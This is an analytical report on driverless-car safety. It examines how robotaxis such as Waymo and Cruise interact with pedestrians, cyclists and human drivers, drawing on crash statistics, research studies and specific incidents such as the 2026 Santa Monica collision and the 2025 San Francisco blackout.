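The alternative is for the car to show that it is stopping by how it moves. Suppose a car travelling at 25 mph has to stop at a crossing. If it starts to brake 30 metres away, it takes 5.4 seconds to stop, at a gentle 2.1 metres per second squared. If it starts to brake only 15 metres away, it takes 2.7 seconds and has to brake twice as hard. Braking earlier gives the pedestrian twice as long to notice that the car is slowing. Pedestrians also don't have to read a message in a particular language or learn what each manufacturer's lights mean.

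Early braking is therefore the better first choice for an approaching car. A display could be more useful once the car has stopped, because people can't tell whether it will stay stopped. This confused people at Stanford. A signal that the car is about to move off might help, as long as the car always moves off when it is shown.

### Cyclists

There is far less evidence about cyclists, and findings about pedestrians may not carry over to them. A pedestrian usually deals with a driverless car for a few seconds at a crossing, whereas a cyclist may ride in front of one for several minutes, unable to see its windscreen and having to trust it to keep its distance.

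The Stanford team filmed cyclists at the traffic circle but did not report their behaviour separately, and couldn't interview them because they were going too fast to be stopped. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which cyclists repeatedly met a car whose driver was disguised as a car seat half the time. In the second session, the researchers asked the cyclists to call out whether anyone was driving. This tests whether cyclists can tell that a car has no driver, but not whether knowing would change how they ride.

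Crash statistics also miss some dangers to cyclists. Streetsblog USA (2026) pointed out that the IIHS comparison of Waymo with human drivers covers only collisions and leaves out dangers such as Waymos parked in bike lanes. If a cyclist swerves around one and is hit by a passing lorry, the crash may never appear in Waymo's record.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The usual crossing cues could not have helped the nine-year-old girl whom a Waymo hit near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into the street. According to the NTSB, the girl came out from between the last two of five cars queuing at a stop sign. The car in front of her, a tall Chevrolet Suburban, hid her from the Waymo's sensors and the Waymo from her, so she could not have judged its speed or read a display on its bonnet.

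Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. She was crossing from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had already covered most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

Santa Monica police said the child hit by a Waymo robotaxi had entered the road outside a crossing and away from the crossing guard, according to *Axios' Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may matter in deciding who was at fault, but children often do this outside schools, and a careful driver allows for it. The central question is whether the car should have been going more slowly before she appeared.

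*Santa Monica Next's NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier, because it was travelling at 17 mph just after leaving a 15 mph zone. This is possible but not certain, because the collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the zone. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it needed less than 4 metres of that distance to slow to 6 mph. It could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph over the other 8 or 9 metres. The car's speed record would show whether it was speeding inside the zone.

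As the previous section explained, Waymo's estimate that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph does not settle whether the car should have been going slower. Waymo made that estimate with its older model, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). The company has since released the research code for its newer model, ReD, for academic use. Outside researchers could therefore try a fairer comparison, but they would need detailed crash data and evidence of how fast careful people drive past a school queue.

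The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to *NHTSA's Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers whether the car was cautious enough, how Waymo's software is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. The document describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB's later account, based on video, puts the SUV in a queue at a stop sign.

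Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings in March, and *Claims Journal's US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the NHTSA investigation on 9 November without reporting an outcome. That day, NHTSA also opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the recorded violations around school buses happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the software meant to prevent them.

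## How do human drivers and automated cars misread each other?

Driverless taxis injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do, but other drivers still run into them from behind. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but the crash can happen partly because the car in front did something people don't expect, such as braking for a hazard that nobody else had noticed. The software can also misread people, for example when it predicts that someone will give way and they don't.

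### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five US areas up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The benefit depends heavily on the type of crash. The table compares the number of injury crashes human drivers would have had over the distance Waymo drove with the number Waymo had, whoever was at fault.

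| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in the human-driver benchmark. Their share is higher because Waymo has far fewer crashes of other types, not because it has more front-to-rear crashes per mile than human drivers.

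The benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Waymo then raises it because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would still be 74%, but the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would fall from 48% to about 23%, assuming all crash types are equally underreported. Waymo's confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in this correction. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents average driving rather than careful driving.

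The 68% reduction mentioned earlier comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by IIHS researchers. The researchers read reports of driverless and supervised crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles. Its cars were empty in almost half of them, which makes the injury figures look better because fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, though, because Waymo's airbag crashes also fell by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

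The two analyses use very different benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's figure reflects the streets its cars drive on and includes an allowance for unreported crashes, whereas the lower figure averages police reports over a much larger urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers on both benchmarks, so that finding is secure, but the exact percentage for one city depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Neither analysis covers other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage.

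### Who runs into whom?

In Wiacek (2026), *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, the US road-safety regulator's analysts examined 446 rear-end crashes that companies had reported by June 2025. The automated car was in front in 97% of them. Many were tiny bumps, but more serious crashes follow the same pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes that happened between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

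Every two-vehicle rear-end crash between human drivers has one striking car and one struck car, so the two roles are equally common. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that driverless cars were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every operator, but it can't show whether driverless cars rarely run into others or others run into them unusually often.

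Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended in 13 crashes and rear-ended another vehicle in only two. Per mile, they rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. Even with so few crashes, the confidence interval excludes any reduction smaller than 63%. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, but that interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so the data are too thin to establish a reduction. The imbalance therefore comes mainly from how seldom Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead. There is no sign that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often than human drivers are.

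Rear-end crashes appeared to be a bigger problem for earlier test cars. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covered crashes from September 2014 to March 2017 and found that conventional cars rear-ended automated ones about twice as often as they rear-ended each other. Those automated cars had different software from later ones and a safety driver, and their companies had to report even trivial contact, which most human drivers never do.

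Another early comparison, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most scenarios, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely during turns.

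The result for turns seems to conflict with Waymo's 96% reduction at junctions. It also seems to conflict with Jang's finding that the share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. But the older sample mixed driverless cars with cars that a person was supervising, and it contained only crashes, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per mile. These data are a reason to check how automated cars perform in poor light, but they are weak evidence about the driverless taxis of 2026.

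### Does it matter how the car in front braked?

The regulator's analysts found that 78% of the driverless cars struck from behind had already stopped, 13% were moving at a lower steady speed and 9% were braking. Braking may have contributed to more than 9% of these crashes, because the "stopped" group includes cars that had stopped only a moment earlier as well as cars that had been waiting at a red light for 20 seconds.

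Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at the same rate, it stops in about 13 metres. The rear car hits it at roughly 19 mph, about 0.3 seconds after it stops, and the crash report will describe a stationary car struck from behind. If the front car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, the same inattentive, tailgating driver would have stopped with room to spare.

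The driver behind is following too closely in both cases, and the front car may have had a good reason to brake hard. The example shows only that braking could still be a cause when a crash is labelled "struck while stopped".

Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking was distorting the results and found none. Driverless cars were stationary in 52% of the serious rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. That is mildly reassuring, but these figures have the same weakness, because they cover only the moment of impact and not the three seconds before.

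The written accounts of these crashes offer some evidence that an automated car can contribute to being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 front-to-rear crashes that would probably or possibly have been reported to the police. The automated car was the striking vehicle in three, but they judged it a likely or possible main contributor in seven. In at least four crashes, then, it may have been the main contributor even though it was not the striking vehicle. Some of the 53 crashes involved other companies' cars, and some involved supervised cars.

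The true number could be higher, because the company operating the car writes the account. When Jang had a language model read the accounts, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes where the recorded points of damage showed that it was. Speed and braking records from the last few seconds before each crash would be much better evidence, but companies don't have to publish them.

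Of the 48 Waymos hit from behind in the serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 24 were stopped at a light or stop sign, where almost any driver would have stopped. Another 13 were moving, six were giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger. The last two groups are the most likely to involve a misunderstanding, since a driver behind may not see the pedestrian or expect a car to stop there.

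### Obedience, hesitation and missing signals

People predict what other drivers will do partly from the rules and partly from how drivers usually bend them. A driver waiting behind another car to turn right often looks left, sees a gap in the traffic, and moves off, assuming the car ahead has gone. If that car is waiting for a larger gap, or has stopped completely at a line that most drivers roll across, the driver behind bumps into it at low speed. Drivers can also misjudge a car that keeps to the speed limit. If it is doing 25 mph where the traffic does 35, a driver behind who looks away for four seconds gets 18 metres closer to it.

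*Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of 12 early test crashes, found that when the other driver was at fault, it was usually because they had expected the automated car to behave differently. The automated car was at fault in one crash, because it had wrongly expected another vehicle to give way.

Hesitation also confuses people, and it can leave an automated car stuck at a four-way stop. The first driver to arrive is supposed to go first, but drivers often arrive almost together and creep forward to settle who goes. In 2009, one of Google's test cars could not get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other cars to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. A human driver would have inched forward as well. The car treated the other drivers' movement as a refusal to give way, when they were probably checking whether it would let them go.

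Merging poses the same difficulty at higher speed. A driver who wants to join a line of traffic speeds up, angles the car towards a gap and watches whether the driver behind the gap makes room. If an automated car waits for a gap that already meets its safety margin, drivers in the next lane may conclude that it isn't trying to merge.

An automated driving system can pass a safety test while driving so cautiously that it would baffle or infuriate the people behind it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware, an open-source driving system, followed another car 120 times without a collision. But when the car ahead moved off, Autoware typically took two seconds to follow. While cruising, its smallest gap in each run was typically 8.5 seconds, or 114 metres at 30 mph. Driving instructors usually recommend two or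 three seconds. None of the robotaxis discussed here use Autoware, and Waymo's cars clearly don't leave such large gaps in city traffic.

Drivers use some signals that software can't replace. When two drivers meet on a narrow street with cars parked on both sides, they work out who should reverse by waving, flashing their lights or shrugging. A driverless car can't wave back, and it may not recognise a wave meant for it.

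### Do drivers treat automated cars differently?

Other drivers may understand the car correctly and take advantage of it. Millard-Ball's argument about pedestrians also applies to drivers, because they can safely cut in front of a car that always gives way.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used 25,906 short recordings of traffic around Waymo's cars to compare how closely human drivers cut in ahead of a Waymo and ahead of other human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in the 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in the 3,172 ahead of human drivers. The difference remained, at 7.51 against 9.25 metres, when the researchers compared only cases with similar speeds.

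A two-metre difference is large when the gap is under ten metres, but the two groups overlap heavily. If you picked one cut-in from each group at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. The most dangerous cut-ins, with gaps of less than 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9% compared with 14%.

Alhuraish and colleagues also found that drivers cut in at higher speed relative to the Waymo, and interpret this as a sign that people expect the Waymo to accommodate them. A more innocent explanation is that a driver who is pulling away needs less room. In 91% of these cases, the driver cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing. The Waymo also tends to leave more space in front of it, which gives people more opportunity to merge. The recordings don't show whether drivers had noticed that the car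 was automated.

In a field test by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Alhuraish and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps when interacting with an automated car and followed it more closely. The researchers attributed this to drivers exploiting the car's defensive style. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) also measured shorter following distances behind an automated car, and Wen and colleagues (2022) found the same in Waymo's recordings.

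In a small field experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2020), some drivers followed a recognisably automated car more closely, others left more room and some drove no differently. Their trust in the technology seemed to matter more than how the car drove. An average can hide these differences because the shorter and longer gaps partly cancel out.

On balance, drivers probably follow automated cars slightly more closely than other cars, and the reasons are not yet clear. They may have learned from the cars' smooth braking that they need less room, which could be a rational adjustment. But following closely is still risky when the car ahead sometimes brakes for things the driver behind can't see. At 30 mph, each metre closer removes only 0.07 seconds of reaction time, but drivers who follow one second behind have very little to spare.

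### Driving more like a person

Companies have responded by making their cars drive less cautiously. In 2025 a Waymo product director, David Margines, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Riders and other drivers noticed the cars changing lanes sooner, pulling away faster and edging into junctions.

There is a good reason for this. If unexpected hesitation causes rear-end crashes, a more decisive car should have fewer of them.

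But some of the habits that make human drivers easy to read are illegal. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California law has allowed police to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.

In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because a test version of Full Self-Driving could roll through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Many people do this every day, but the regulator treated it as a safety defect. In October 2025 Tesla nonetheless introduced a faster, pushier driving style called "Mad Max", and the regulator asked the company about it.

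A company that programs its cars to roll through stop signs can reverse that decision. But a system that learns from recordings of human driving could pick up violations that no engineer chose. The recordings contain plenty of violations as well as useful habits, and a rolling stop looks like competent driving unless somebody labels it as a mistake.

It isn't known whether assertive driving has made Waymo's cars safer or more dangerous. Waymo's published crash rates combine all its software versions, so they can't be used to compare the newer style with the older one. Illegal passing of school buses by Waymo's cars became a serious problem during the same period, but nobody has shown that assertive driving caused it.

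A reasonable policy would let automated cars communicate more forcefully where the law doesn't settle who goes first, such as when several drivers reach a junction together. It would still require them to follow rules strictly when those rules protect people who can't negotiate, such as a child crossing to a school bus, who relies on every driver stopping.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Sometimes a human driver creates a situation that the software then misreads. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco when the light turned green for traffic. She crossed the lane of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and stopped in the next lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, knocking her into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

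The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. Teoh and colleagues note that this probably added to her injuries.

The software had recorded the collision as an impact on the car's side. Moving out of traffic is usually right after a minor crash like that, but here it was safe only if the car had located the other person involved. Cruise's design relied on the software's classification and had no adequate check that nobody was under the car. A human driver who had just seen a person fall in front of the car would have known not to move, even without knowing exactly where she was.

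The earlier assumption that the woman would stay out of the car's lane may also have contributed, though there was no obvious reason to expect her back. A cautious driver might have held back on seeing her stranded in front of moving traffic, but it is uncertain whether that would have prevented the second impact.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. The change addressed the immediate error but did not repair Cruise's relationship with regulators, who had found that its first reports left out the dragging. California had already suspended its driverless permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never tested the new software in a driverless service.

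### The power failure of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as drivers in California must, but many stopped at junctions and stayed there, blocking other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

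Waymo said afterwards that its cars had passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, however, the car sent a remote worker a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. So many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind.

The cars had mostly recognised dark traffic signals. The problem was the assumption that they would seldom need confirmation at the same time, and that waiting for it would do no harm. Human drivers at the same junctions had nobody to ask, so they crept forward and waved each other through. A Waymo that stayed still when it was clearly its turn would have looked broken to them, and the sensible response was to drive around it, which gave the car more movement to interpret.

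Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, without requesting a check first. It also revised its emergency procedures and its training for the fire and police services. Without that check, each car depends more on its own prediction of who will go next, at junctions where drivers are improvising. This may well be safer, but the 7,000 successful crossings can't establish that without the number that failed.
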